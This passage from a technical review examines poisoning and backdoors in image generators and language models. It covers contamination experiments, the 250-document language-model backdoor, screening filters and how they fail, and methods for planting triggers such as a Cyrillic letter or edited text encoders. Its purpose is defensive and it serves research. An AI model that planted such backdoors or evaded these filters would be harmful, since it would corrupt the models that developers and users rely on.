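The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in the training set of 7.9 million images and 26.2% in the set of one million. When 1.2% of the images in each set were unsafe, the two sets gave similar results, although the larger had about eight times as many unsafe images. Both comparisons suggest that the effect depends on the proportion of unsafe images rather than their number. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which pushes a model to match the mix of images in its data. The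 set of 100,000 led to a higher share of unsafe outputs than its proportion of unsafe images predicts, perhaps because such a small set lacks variety.

Images were also repeated more often in the smaller training set, which could explain the difference in outputs. Every model trained for 100,000 steps with 256 images per step, or 25.6 million image views. A model with 7.9 million images trained on each one about three times, while a model with one million trained on each about 26 times. The same 96,000 unsafe images therefore accounted for about 310,000 views in the larger set and 2.5 million in the smaller one.

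To separate the effect of proportion from that of repetition, the researchers trained another model for twice as long on data that was 0.6% unsafe. Its share of unsafe outputs barely changed, from 18.4% after 100,000 steps to 18.8% after 200,000. By then it had trained on unsafe images about as many times as the 1.2% model had after 100,000 steps, but the 1.2% model produced 20.0% unsafe outputs on the same prompts. This suggests that proportion matters more than repetition, but the result comes from a single run, and the gap between the two models is only about twice the sampling error of either figure.

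The effect also levelled off. Raising the share of unsafe training images from 0% to 1.2% added about four percentage points to the share of unsafe outputs, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added only one. Halving heavy contamination may therefore help a developer little, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last few percent. Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. A model three times as large gave nearly the same results, with 16.3% unsafe outputs when there were no unsafe training images and 19.7% when their share was 1.2%.

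Results can vary even when the training data stays the same, so a single model is a poor test of the data's effect. The researchers repeated the 0% and 1.2% experiments with five training runs each and several sets of starting noise. The averages were 17.7% and 21.8% respectively, a clear difference, but individual results for the clean data ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%.

### Why ordinary prompts did not reveal the contamination

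Of the 10,000 test prompts, 9,000 were adversarial, meaning they were meant to draw out unsafe images. On these, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 18.3% with no unsafe training images to 29.2% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe. The other 1,000 prompts were harmless, and each model produced 5 to 15 unsafe images from them, with no trend. A test of that size would miss a very small effect, but it rules out an increase close to the one seen with adversarial prompts.

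The captions probably explain the difference. A model trained on unsafe images learns to produce them for captions similar to the ones they came with, and a request for a bowl of fruit isn't similar. In *Silent Branding Attack*, the captions didn't mention the logo, and the model added it to ordinary scenes. A developer who tests only everyday prompts can therefore miss material that appears with other prompts.

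The kind of image mattered as well as the amount. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original data but accounted for only 0.8 of the four added points, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8. A single contamination figure for a whole dataset does not show these differences, so a developer should measure each category separately.

### Unsafe outputs from clean data

The model with no flagged training images still produced unsafe outputs 16.6% of the time. The filter may have missed some images, so the researchers trained a model only on images that four classifiers all labeled safe, but the figure fell only to 13.6%. Training on real web photographs instead of synthetic pictures raised it to 23.1%. Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to drop unsafe concepts, lowered it to 9.6%.

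Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can combine safe elements into an unsafe picture. A model that has learned about kitchen knives, people and red liquid separately may be able to draw a stabbing. They mainly ruled out other causes, so this explanation is plausible but not proven. Either way, an unsafe picture is not evidence that someone put unsafe pictures in the training data. The remaining 16.6% also weakens the paper's claim of a 17-fold amplification, from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe outputs, because most of those outputs would have appeared anyway.

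Later training can undo part of the benefit of filtering. The researchers fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe. The share of unsafe outputs rose for every model, from 16.6% to 25.3% for the one with clean training data and from 26.4% to 32.2% for the most contaminated one. This is likely because the models became better at drawing in general, including what adversarial prompts request. An increase in unsafe pictures after fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the fine-tuning set was poisoned, and developers should repeat safety tests after each round of training.

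### A near-constant number of documents in language models

Experiments on language models, by contrast, seem to show that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is normal. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

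The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference for a given number of poisoned ones.

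The number 250 is specific to this backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026), which covers 161 fine-tuning runs on one language model, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but a backdoor took roughly 750 to 1,000 examples to form. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, but did not test whether theirs would survive the full training of a commercial model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors can survive later training on clean data, but that cutting the poison rate from 0.1% to 0.0005% reduced success from 20% of prompts to 1.4% in single runs.

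### Whether the two results conflict

Souly and colleagues tested a model's response to one rare phrase, while Friedrich and colleagues measured a general tendency across thousands of different prompts. Clean text almost never contains the rare phrase, so adding more of it gives the model almost no examples of how to respond to the phrase normally, and the concept share of the poison stays close to 100% however large the dataset becomes. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, additional safe images counteract the unsafe ones because they teach the model other ways to draw people, bodies and objects.

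The experiments also differed in what they held constant. Each poisoned document appeared the same number of times in the training of small and large language models, because the larger models trained for longer. The image models all trained for the same number of steps, so the unsafe images appeared more often when they made up a larger share of the training data. A rule based only on how often poisoned data appears during training would fit most of the results from both studies.

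Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, provide some support for separating broad effects from narrow ones. They measured how poison harms a language model's performance on ordinary text, rather than whether a trigger works. The harm roughly followed the formula

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and ε is the poison rate. C and a are numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Under this formula the harm grows smoothly from the first poisoned example, whereas the backdoor of Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. Halder and colleagues did not vary count and share independently, however, so their result cannot show which of the two causes the harm.

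Taken together, the evidence suggests that the best measure depends on how much clean data competes with the poison.

| What the poison changes | Clean data that competes with it | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| The response to a rare trigger | Almost none, however large the dataset | Count |
| The meaning of one word | Images of that concept and related ones | Concept share |
| A general tendency | Much of the dataset | Poison rate |

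None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but it gives developers a reason to take a few hundred suspicious images seriously even when they are a tiny fraction of the data. If the images' captions share an unusual word or character, that fraction is a poor measure of how much the images could change the model.

### Counts and triggers in image pretraining

It is unknown whether a near-constant number of examples can also plant a trigger in an image generator. A limited search found no study that trained image generators from scratch and varied the number of triggered examples separately from their share of the training data.

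The closest evidence comes from ordinary images. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images of a person or an art style Stable Diffusion needed to imitate them. A rare name resembles a trigger because few other images give it a different meaning. Training many models would have cost too much, so the researchers took 400 names or styles in each of four groups, counted the matching training images, and looked for the point at which imitation improved sharply.

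| Group | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 (2.3 billion pairs) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (5.85 billion pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

A dataset 2.5 times as large should need 2.5 times as many images if only their share of the dataset mattered, or the same number if only the count mattered. The actual numbers were 1.2 to 1.7 times as large. This comparison can't settle the question, because the later model also had a different text encoder, which Verma and colleagues consider the likely cause of the increase. But it shows that a few hundred images among billions can be enough for a model to learn something specific.

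The study also shows how easily a developer can miscount the images of a person in a training set. The researchers first found only 172 images of the actress Thandiwe Newton, too few to explain how well the model imitated her, and then found another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie". Another celebrity had 706 images but appeared alone in only six, and the model imitated her poorly. A search for suspicious images should therefore include alternative spellings, and developers cannot tell from a count alone how much each image affects the model.

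The amount of poisoned data a deliberate attack needs depends on the method. *TooBad* (2026) reports that 2023 backdoor attacks on diffusion models failed completely at poison rates from 0.1% to 1%, while a newer one often succeeded. The attack in *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) needed only a few dozen poisoned examples per target image, but it attacked CLIP, which is not an image generator. The effect of the poison also depends on the user's settings. Pan and colleagues found that poisoned models produced the attacker's pattern more often when users increased guidance, the setting that makes a picture follow the prompt more closely.

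### Tracing a picture back to its training images

A developer who finds a suspicious output may want to know which training image caused it. In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published a study suggesting that this question often has no answer for ordinary images. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they built generators from many smaller parts, each trained on a different portion of the data. To find out what a generator would have produced without a certain image, they switched off every part trained on that image. This gives an exact answer for that type of generator without retraining it.

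*'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a study in which researchers built 24 image generators, with training sets from 256 to more than 160,000 images. For each generated picture, they measured the largest change that removing any one training item could cause. This change shrank steadily as the training set grew. The same happened when they removed everything by one artist or every photograph of one person. In one test, they removed each of 744 artists in turn. They also trained 1,282 separate small models as a check and found the same pattern.

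The study used ordinary images rather than poisoned ones, so its result does not mean that poison becomes harmless in a large dataset. If one photograph of a dog is removed, the model can still learn what dogs look like from thousands of others. Poisoned images work as a group, and the model learns something from them that it would not learn from the clean data. Removing one of 250 poisoned documents would probably also change little, but removing all 250 would remove the only source of the backdoor.

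Wright (2026), in *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*, points out that commercial generators train on far more data than the models in this study. Tracing their outputs to single images is therefore likely to be even harder. An investigator is more likely to find a cause by looking for groups of images that share a logo, an unusual caption or an origin, and then comparing models trained with and without the whole group.

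## Screening images and captions before training

A trainer can remove some poisoned examples before they reach a model. It makes sense to run the checks in order of how much compute they need, from simple file comparisons to a small training run. Each check misses at least one published attack.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare files with published fingerprints | Images that changed after the dataset's release | Poison already present at release |
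| Remove duplicates | Many copies of one poisoned image | Different images that share a logo or trigger |
| Compare each caption with its image | Mislabelled images | Clean-label poison and unmentioned logos |
| Look for patterns across many images | Repeated logos, phrases and false associations | Small groups, and patterns the chosen encoder does not register |
| Train a small model on the data | Effects that appear with ordinary prompts | Backdoors whose trigger the tester does not try |

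### Matching files and removing duplicates

The first check compares every downloaded image with the fingerprint that the dataset's makers recorded. Carlini and colleagues showed that this stops someone who buys an expired domain from serving new images under the old captions. It doesn't catch images that were already poisoned when the makers recorded the fingerprints, because those files still match.

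A trainer should also record where each image came from, when it arrived and which person or model wrote its caption. A trainer who later finds one bad image can use these records to remove everything else from the same source, though the records alone aren't enough to identify bad images.

Removing duplicates limits how often a model trains on any one picture, which weakens attacks that rely on repetition. Fingerprints find exact copies, while a search in feature space also finds resized or lightly edited ones. This search can sometimes expose poison that clusters around one kind of image. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of filters for image-text data, measured how densely other images surround each example in feature space. At a false positive rate of 5%, this measure flagged 75% of the poison from the MP-Nav attack but only 3% to 7% from four other attacks, about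 as much as random selection would.

### Testing whether caption and image agree

Trainers usually check captions with CLIP, which places images and texts in a shared feature space. They measure how close each caption is to its image and discard the pairs with the lowest scores. A newer filter, VDC, uses a multimodal language model to look for contradictions between image and caption.

The CLIP score and VDC can both catch false captions. In tests by Li and colleagues, the CLIP score removed 97% of the poison from one older attack that pairs images with the attacker's captions, and all of it from another. VDC removed 98% of the poison from the first and 32% from the second. The CLIP score removed none of the poison from MP-Nav or a similar attack, Shadowcast, which both link one concept to another through plausible pairs of images and captions. VDC removed 14% of the Shadowcast poison and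 none from MP-Nav. It also discarded 23% of clean examples on average.

Even a more accurate check of captions against images would miss clean-label poison, because its captions are correct. For example, "a backpack on a sunny hill" is still a correct caption after someone adds a logo to the backpack. In *Silent Branding Attack*, adding logos changed the image-caption match score by only about 0.01 on average. The sign of poisoning is the number of images that share the logo, which a filter cannot measure if it checks each image-caption pair separately.

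An attacker can alter an image so that an automatic captioning model describes it wrongly. Checking the caption with the same model will probably repeat the mistake, so a trainer should use a different one.

### Looking for repeated logos

*Silent Branding Attack* tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's vision-language model from 2024, as a filter. When GPT-4o examined one image at a time, it rejected poisoned images only slightly more often than it wrongly rejected clean ones. When it was given several images together and asked about the whole set, it could pick out the repeated logo in the paper's examples, and once it had detected the logo in one image, it kept detecting it in later ones. Joining four images into a single picture often worked too, but still let some poisoned images through.

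The demonstration used a handful of examples, and the paper gives no detection rate. The researchers also found long sets of images expensive to process. Newer models may recognise logos better, but the trainer still has to group images that share the logo. At the lowest rate in the paper's main tests, where a quarter of the dataset contains the logo, four random images include at least two with the logo about 26% of the time. If one image in a thousand contains it, the chance falls to about six in a million.

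Grouping images by subject or caption wording improves these odds when an attacker has concentrated the logo. In another test, the researchers put logos only on images of backpacks. Poisoning 5% of the whole dataset this way made the logo appear in 48.5% of generated pictures. A trainer who looked at the backpack images together would be much more likely to notice the logo than one who sampled the full dataset. The logo detector the researchers used to count their successes would not help, because it needs a reference picture of the logo.

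### TraceGuard and joint influence

Li and colleagues started from what an attack needs in order to work. An attacker can make each poisoned pair look normal, but the pairs must still push the model towards the same behaviour, and strongly enough to overcome a much larger amount of clean data. The researchers wrote the effect of the poison as

ΔJ = R + ε · Σ I(z)

Here J measures how strongly the model shows the attacker's behaviour, and ΔJ is the increase that the poison causes. The poison rate is ε. Each z is a pattern that several poisoned examples share, such as a trigger phrase or a link between two concepts, and I(z) is the joint contribution of the examples with that pattern. R covers everything this approximation leaves out. If the attack needs an increase of at least κ, and R alone is too small to provide it, then

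largest I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (ε · |Z|)

where |Z| is the number of patterns. With everything else fixed, an attacker who halves the poison rate doubles the contribution that the strongest pattern must make. That contribution grows when the pattern occurs in more of the poisoned examples, and when their effects on the model's weights add up instead of cancelling out. Neither condition requires a false caption.

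The formula concerns influence during training, which a trainer cannot measure beforehand. TraceGuard therefore checks for indirect signs of it. It uses a public CLIP model to find each example's ten nearest neighbours among the images and among the texts, and calculates six features.

| Feature | How TraceGuard calculates it | Suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | Finds similar images and compares their captions with this one | Captions differ |
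| Text-to-image support | Finds similar captions and compares their images with this one | Images differ |
| Neighbour disagreement | Moves to similar images and then similar texts, and compares the result with the reverse order | The two routes lead to different examples |
| Image-text support gap | Compares how close the example is to the same neighbours in images and in text | Close in one, distant in the other |
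| Text-span frequency | Counts how often the example's most common short phrase appears in the dataset | A phrase recurs often |
| Text-span erasure gain | Deletes one phrase and checks whether the caption now fits those of similar images better | The fit improves sharply |

Different features detect different attacks. At a false positive rate of 5%, text-span frequency alone found all the poison from one trigger-word attack but almost none from Shadowcast. Neighbour disagreement found 90% of the Shadowcast poison. For BadCLIP, an attack with a visual trigger, the best single feature found only 28%.

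TraceGuard therefore combines the features into five rankings and counts, for each example, how many rankings place it in the top 10%. It picks the ranking that agrees best with the others and looks for a point where this count drops, which gives a first set of suspects. It then looks for uncommon phrases that many suspects share, or for a small group with much more extreme values than the rest. Either group of examples can replace the first set if it stands out more clearly. The amount of data removed thus varies between datasets, and the trainer does not need to know the poison rate.

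### Results over 19 attack configurations

On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The table compares it with the two caption filters on five of the attacks.

| | CLIP score | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning: poison removed | 100% | 32% | 100% |
| ToxicTextCLIP: poison removed | 93.7% | 93.8% | 91.3% |
| C² Attack: poison removed | 1.1% | 18.3% | 99.6% |
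| Shadowcast: poison removed | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| MP-Nav: poison removed | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average of all 19: poison removed | 36.5% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
| Average of all 19: clean data removed | 4.6% | 23.0% | 5.4% |

The researchers also trained models on the filtered data. The attack's success measure fell to 1% or less in 13 of the 19 configurations, though a few of the attacks had little effect to begin with. Against an attack called BadCLIP++, the success rate was 4.2% after TraceGuard and 88.8% after removing the same number of random examples, so discarding data alone did not explain the improvement.

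None of these models generates images. Eight configurations involved models that match images with text, nine involved models that write text about images, and two adapted attacks on image encoders. The argument about joint influence should also apply to diffusion models, since they too learn from many examples together. The six features may not transfer as easily, because they all depend on the text paired with each image, and the poisoned images in *Silent Branding Attack* have varied, accurate captions and share only a small visual detail. Some features also compare images with each other, but they compare whole images and could miss a logo on a bag.

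Removing most of the poison also does not guarantee that an attack fails. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the ToxicTextCLIP poison, yet the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, the researchers removed only the poison that TraceGuard had found and kept all the clean data, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Removing the poison it had missed as well cut the success rate to 1.6%. Filtering by CLIP score, which takes less compute, removed slightly more of this poison and roughly halved the attack's success rate. A trainer with enough compute for TraceGuard therefore still has reason to filter by CLIP score too.

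Li and colleagues report several other failures:

- TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of a clean dataset that mixed several sources. Within that mixture it discarded 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another.
- With one version of CLIP it found all the BadCLIP++ poison, and with another it found 1%.
- When four attacks shared one dataset, it found most of the poison from three of them and almost none from BadCLIP++.
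- An attacker who knew the method could lower its detection rate for one attack from 100% to about 13% without making the attack ineffective.

The uneven losses in the mixed dataset matter for an image generator because a filter that treats unusual examples as suspicious may remove rare subjects and styles. Running the filter separately on each source and checking a sample of what it removes would at least reveal such losses.

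### An illustration with 100 million pairs

As an illustration, suppose a trainer has 100 million image-caption pairs, 10,000 of them poisoned, and a filter whose performance matches TraceGuard's averages.

The filter removes 9,840 poisoned pairs and leaves 160, but it also removes about 5.4 million clean pairs. Only about one in 550 of the discarded pairs is poisoned, so someone who inspects a few dozen will probably find no poison and may conclude that the filter is faulty. Whether the remaining 160 matter depends on the attack. They could hardly change how the model draws people in general, but Nightshade corrupted a prompt in SDXL with fewer than 100 images made for that model.

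The real result could be much worse, because the poison rate in this example is only 0.01%. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, TraceGuard removed 10% of each dataset but found none of the poison at the four rates they tested between 0% and 5%. With the same performance in this example, the trainer would lose about 10 million clean pairs and keep all 10,000 poisoned ones. But in the main comparison, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poison in a dataset that was only about 0.3% poison, judging by the published removal figures. Detection seems to depend on which clean examples surround the poison as well as on how much poison there is.

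Computing time is another obstacle at this size. The largest dataset in the study had about 592,000 examples, and extracting and scoring its features took 79 to 107 minutes. If that time keeps growing in proportion to the data, 100 million pairs would take 9 to 13 days on the same equipment, before selection begins.

### Training a small model first

The last check is to train a small model, or an adapter for a larger one, on part of the data and examine the pictures it generates. This can reveal poison that is hard to see in the training images, since Pan and colleagues found that a model can produce an attacker's pattern more often than the pattern appears in its training data. The trainer generates pictures from varied prompts and looks for objects, logos or features that the prompts didn't mention. Comparing these pictures with ones from a model trained on trusted data helps separate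 poison from ordinary bias.

A short training run may end before the logo appears. *Silent Branding Attack* generated four pictures after each epoch (a full pass through the training data) and recorded when the logo first appeared. This took about 10 epochs on average when every image in the Midjourney set contained a logo, 28 when a quarter of them did, and 82 on the smaller tarot set. Generating more pictures at each check would probably reveal the logo sooner.

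A small model trained on a sample of the dataset can miss a backdoor that the full model would learn. A random 1% of the dataset has about the same poison rate as the whole, so broad effects should still appear. But if an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples, as the language-model backdoors in the previous section did, the sample may contain too few. If the dataset had 250 poisoned examples, a 1% sample would include two or three. Even if the small model did learn the backdoor, the tester would see it only by using the trigger. The small model should also use the same image encoder as the final one, because clean-label poison made for one encoder may have little effect on another.

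### Detecting and removing protective alterations

Glaze and Nightshade leave captions correct but change pixels in a recognisable way. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used this to detect treated images and remove the treatment. Glaze and Nightshade are freely available, so the researchers could treat as many images as they liked and learn what the alterations have in common. In the test, LightShed identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. A single model could detect alterations from several tools.

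Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how it works. A neural network learns to ignore what a picture shows and to reproduce only the alteration. LightShed then measures the entropy of the network's output, or how varied and unpredictable it is, and flags the picture if the result passes a threshold. To clean a flagged picture, it subtracts the estimated alteration:

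cleaned picture = treated picture − estimated alteration

This is possible because the alterations are more regular than the pictures that contain them. Martin and colleagues found that the alterations made by Glaze and Nightshade follow the shapes and textures of the original image instead of spreading like random noise. Using both tools on one picture made the alterations easier to detect, so combining them may reduce an artist's protection.

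LightShed recognises known tools, according to a University of Cambridge announcement, and its result for Nightshade does not show how it would handle a new kind of alteration. A perfect score on clean test images also does not rule out errors in a huge dataset. A false positive rate of 0.01%, which a modest test could easily miss, would flag 10,000 clean images out of 100 million.

LightShed can protect trainers from poisoned images, but it also removes the protection that artists add to their work. Foerster and colleagues present it as a warning to artists and a way to encourage better tools, and they share the code on request by email, according to the LightShed project page. A trainer who only wants to avoid poison can leave out every flagged image instead of cleaning it, which also respects the artist's evident wish to keep the work out of training.

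The Glaze team has disputed similar claims before. An earlier method, IMPRESS, searched for a picture close to the treated one that a diffusion model's encoder and decoder could reproduce more faithfully. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team ran the IMPRESS code and found that it had little effect for artists who were not already famous historical figures. This is a fair objection, because a model that learned Van Gogh's style from its original training data can imitate him whether or not the cleaning worked. However, it does not address LightShed's detection results.

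### Training on images that may still contain poison

Another option is to change the training so that altered pixels have less effect. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies this for textual inversion, a way of teaching a finished model a new object from a few pictures. The trainer adjusts only the numbers that represent one new word, not the model's weights. Artists and photographers can make textual inversion fail by slightly altering their pictures.

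The researchers found that these alterations act mainly when an image contains low to moderate noise, roughly the first 600 of Stable Diffusion's 1,000 noise steps. This is because the model learns little at either extreme. When a picture contains almost no noise, the denoiser has nothing to predict the noise from, so its best prediction is close to zero whatever the picture or prompt, and training changes the new word little. When the picture is almost pure noise, the denoiser can nearly copy its input, which leaves little error to learn from. Most learning therefore happens in between, towards the low-noise end. The programs that compute the alterations rely on the same training error, so the alterations have most of their effect there too.

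The alterations also make the model focus less on the object. With clean pictures, the error decreased mostly in the region that showed the object, but with poisoned ones it decreased by the same proportion inside and outside that region.

The resulting defence, Safe-Zone Training, compresses the pictures as JPEG files, which disrupts fine pixel patterns. It trains only on the noisier steps and ignores errors outside the object and a narrow margin around it. The researchers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six kinds of poison and measured how closely the generated pictures resembled clean pictures of the object.

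| Training method | Average similarity with poisoned pictures |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.21 |
| AdvClean, an earlier defence | 0.26 |
| JPEG compression alone | 0.37 |
| JPEG compression and noisier steps | 0.43 |
| Safe-Zone Training | 0.46 |

Undefended training on clean pictures also scored 0.46, so the defence recovered essentially all the lost similarity. It didn't harm training on clean pictures, where the score rose slightly to 0.48. JPEG compression, which takes almost no compute, supplied more than half of the improvement.

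Safe-Zone Training works against fine pixel changes that spread over the whole picture. A logo on the object would probably survive all three steps, because it remains visible after compression and lies inside the region the trainer has selected for learning. A false caption would probably survive too, because none of the steps involves checking captions.

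## Backdoors in finished models and add-on files

Someone who downloads a finished model can't screen its training data, because the file contains only weights. The uploader may have trained the model on poisoned images, changed the training program or edited the weights by hand, and the download page would look the same in each case.

What a file can do depends on which parts of the generator it contains. A complete model includes both the text encoder and the denoiser, so a backdoor could be in either. Adapters change one or both. An embedding file, made by textual inversion, holds only the numbers for one new word. People also share text encoders separately. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TWIST*, counted 114,700 downloads of the most popular one on Civitai. They also cite an analysis that found one Hugging Face model, with more than 33,000 downloads in a month, highly likely to contain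 a backdoor, but they don't say whether it was an image generator.

### Two aims in every attack

The attacker wants the model to produce the target when the trigger is present and to behave as before when it is absent. Attacks that train the model usually combine these aims in one quantity, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L = L_normal + β · L_backdoor

L_backdoor measures how far the response to a triggered input is from the target. L_normal measures how far the response to an ordinary input has moved from that of the clean model, and β sets the balance between them. The attacker often keeps an unchanged copy of the model as a reference and trains the altered model to respond to a triggered "dog" prompt as the copy responds to "cat", and to everything else as the copy does. Methods that edit the weights directly skip this training, but they also penalize moving the weights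 far from their original values.

A few ordinary test prompts reveal little about a downloaded model, because an attacker using L_normal has already trained it to respond normally to them.

Researchers have used five main types of target. Suppose the prompt is "a dog on the bench" and contains a trigger.

| Target type | What the model draws |
|---|---|
| Fixed image | The same stored picture every time, whatever the prompt |
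| Patch | A dog on a bench, with a small fixed image in one corner |
| Added object | A dog on a bench, with a cat beside it |
| Replaced object | A cat on a bench |
| Added style | A dog on a bench, as a black-and-white photograph |

A backdoor that produces a fixed image is the easiest to recognise, because a clean model gives a different picture each time the starting noise changes. One that adds an object or style can be mistaken for an ordinary quirk of the model.

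### How a prompt for a dog can yield a cat

In a clean model, the text encoder turns each word of "a dog on the bench" into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. The cross-attention layers in the denoiser multiply each list by two tables of weights. The first product, called the key, determines which regions of the image the word affects, and the second, called the value, determines what the word adds to those regions.

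An attacker who wants a cat can interfere at several points.

| Where the backdoor acts | What changes | What stays normal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | A pattern in the noise leads the denoiser to a cat | The prompt and the encoder's output |
| Entry for one word | The stored numbers for a new word describe a cat | Every other word |
| Text encoder | The triggered "dog" prompt gets the numbers for "cat" | The denoiser, which correctly draws what it receives |
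| Cross-attention weights | The numbers for "dog" produce the keys and values of "cat" | The encoder's output |
| Whole denoiser | The denoiser removes noise towards a cat when the trigger is present | The encoder's output |
| Adapter | Extra weights change the encoder, the denoiser or both | The file of the base model |

The picture is the same in every case, so an investigator can't tell from it which part to suspect. Swapping in a clean text encoder would restore the dog if the fault were in the encoder, but not if it were in the denoiser.

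### Triggers in the starting noise

Some of the first backdoors in diffusion models had triggers that no prompt can contain. BadDiffusion (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) and TrojDiff (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) add a pattern to the random noise from which generation starts. The attacker needs control of the training program, because poisoned examples need a third term in the formula that mixes pictures with noise:

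xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x* + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε + kₜ · r

Here x* is the target image, r is the trigger pattern, and kₜ is a number that grows with the amount of noise. By the last noising step, the picture has almost vanished, leaving noise in an ordinary example and noise plus the trigger pattern in a poisoned one. Over many examples, each pixel averages zero in the ordinary noise and the corresponding pixel value of r in the triggered noise.

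The denoiser therefore learns to turn ordinary noise into ordinary pictures and shifted noise into the target. When it starts from shifted noise, it has to remove a little of the pattern along with the noise at each step. This moves its predictions in a consistent direction, and several detectors check for that shift.

Both attacks reliably produced their targets, but on small generators of faces and of CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) argues that such attacks apply to generators without prompts and don't work for text-to-image models. VillanDiffusion, a later framework from the BadDiffusion researchers, extended the approach to more types of diffusion model and to triggers in captions.

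Noise triggers are also harder to use because most text-to-image programs generate the noise from a seed number. An attacker would have to alter the program or persuade the user to load a prepared noise file.

### Backdoors in the text encoder

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by changing only its text encoder. The attacker needs a copy of the public encoder and a collection of English sentences, but no images and no access to the victim's other components. Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes on a single graphics card.

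The best-known trigger from Struppek and colleagues is the Cyrillic letter о, which looks identical to the Latin o but has a different character code. Swapping one for the other changes the encoder's input without visibly changing the prompt. Few users would type the Cyrillic letter by accident, so the attacker needs a way to get it into prompts. The researchers suggest a website that offers to improve people's prompts. A prompt that users copy from a forum would work too.

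A single encoder could hold 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger, and lose only a little accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. The attack sometimes left traces of the original prompt in the picture, and it had trouble changing the appearance of celebrities.

An encoder backdoor can only trigger images that the denoiser can already generate. Struppek and colleagues point out that the attack fails if the denoiser's training data lacked the target concept. Producing a new company logo or an exact stored photograph would therefore usually require changes to the denoiser.

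TWIST, an attack by Li and colleagues, needs even less computation. It edits one layer of the encoder directly, without training data, in about 25 seconds. It changes 2.4 million weights, compared with 123 million for Rickrolling, and succeeded in 91% of cases on average in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In their example, the trigger is the word "dog", so every user who asks for a dog gets a cat, which makes the backdoor far easier to find than one triggered by a Cyrillic letter.

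### Generators with several text encoders

Newer generators often combine several text encoders, which might protect against a backdoor in one of them because the clean ones still pass on the real prompt. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tuning Just Enough* on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has two CLIP encoders, the smaller CLIP-L and the larger CLIP-G, and a much larger language-model encoder, T5-XXL. They tampered with every combination of the three and looked for the smallest combination that worked as well as changing them all.

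| What the attacker changes | Smallest sufficient set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One object, such as a dog into a cat | CLIP-G | 100% |
| The style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% |
| An action, such as pointing into holding | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% |
| The whole picture | All three | 97.8% |

The clean encoders offered some protection against replacing the whole picture, since tampering with just the two CLIP encoders succeeded in only 70% of cases. They offered none against replacing a single object. A user who verified only the T5-XXL file, which contains about 85% of the encoder weights, would therefore miss a backdoor that turns dogs into cats.

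The lower result for actions did not improve when the researchers changed all three encoders. They suggest that how two figures in a picture interact depends partly on the denoiser. An automatic question-answering model judged these pictures, so some of the apparent failures may be errors in its judgment.

Chen and colleagues' method, MELT, puts the backdoor in adapters for the encoders, so the attacker doesn't have to distribute whole encoders. The adapters have at most 11.4 million weights, about 0.2% of the encoders' combined 5.6 billion, and matched the results of full training for all four kinds of target.

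### Backdoors in the denoiser

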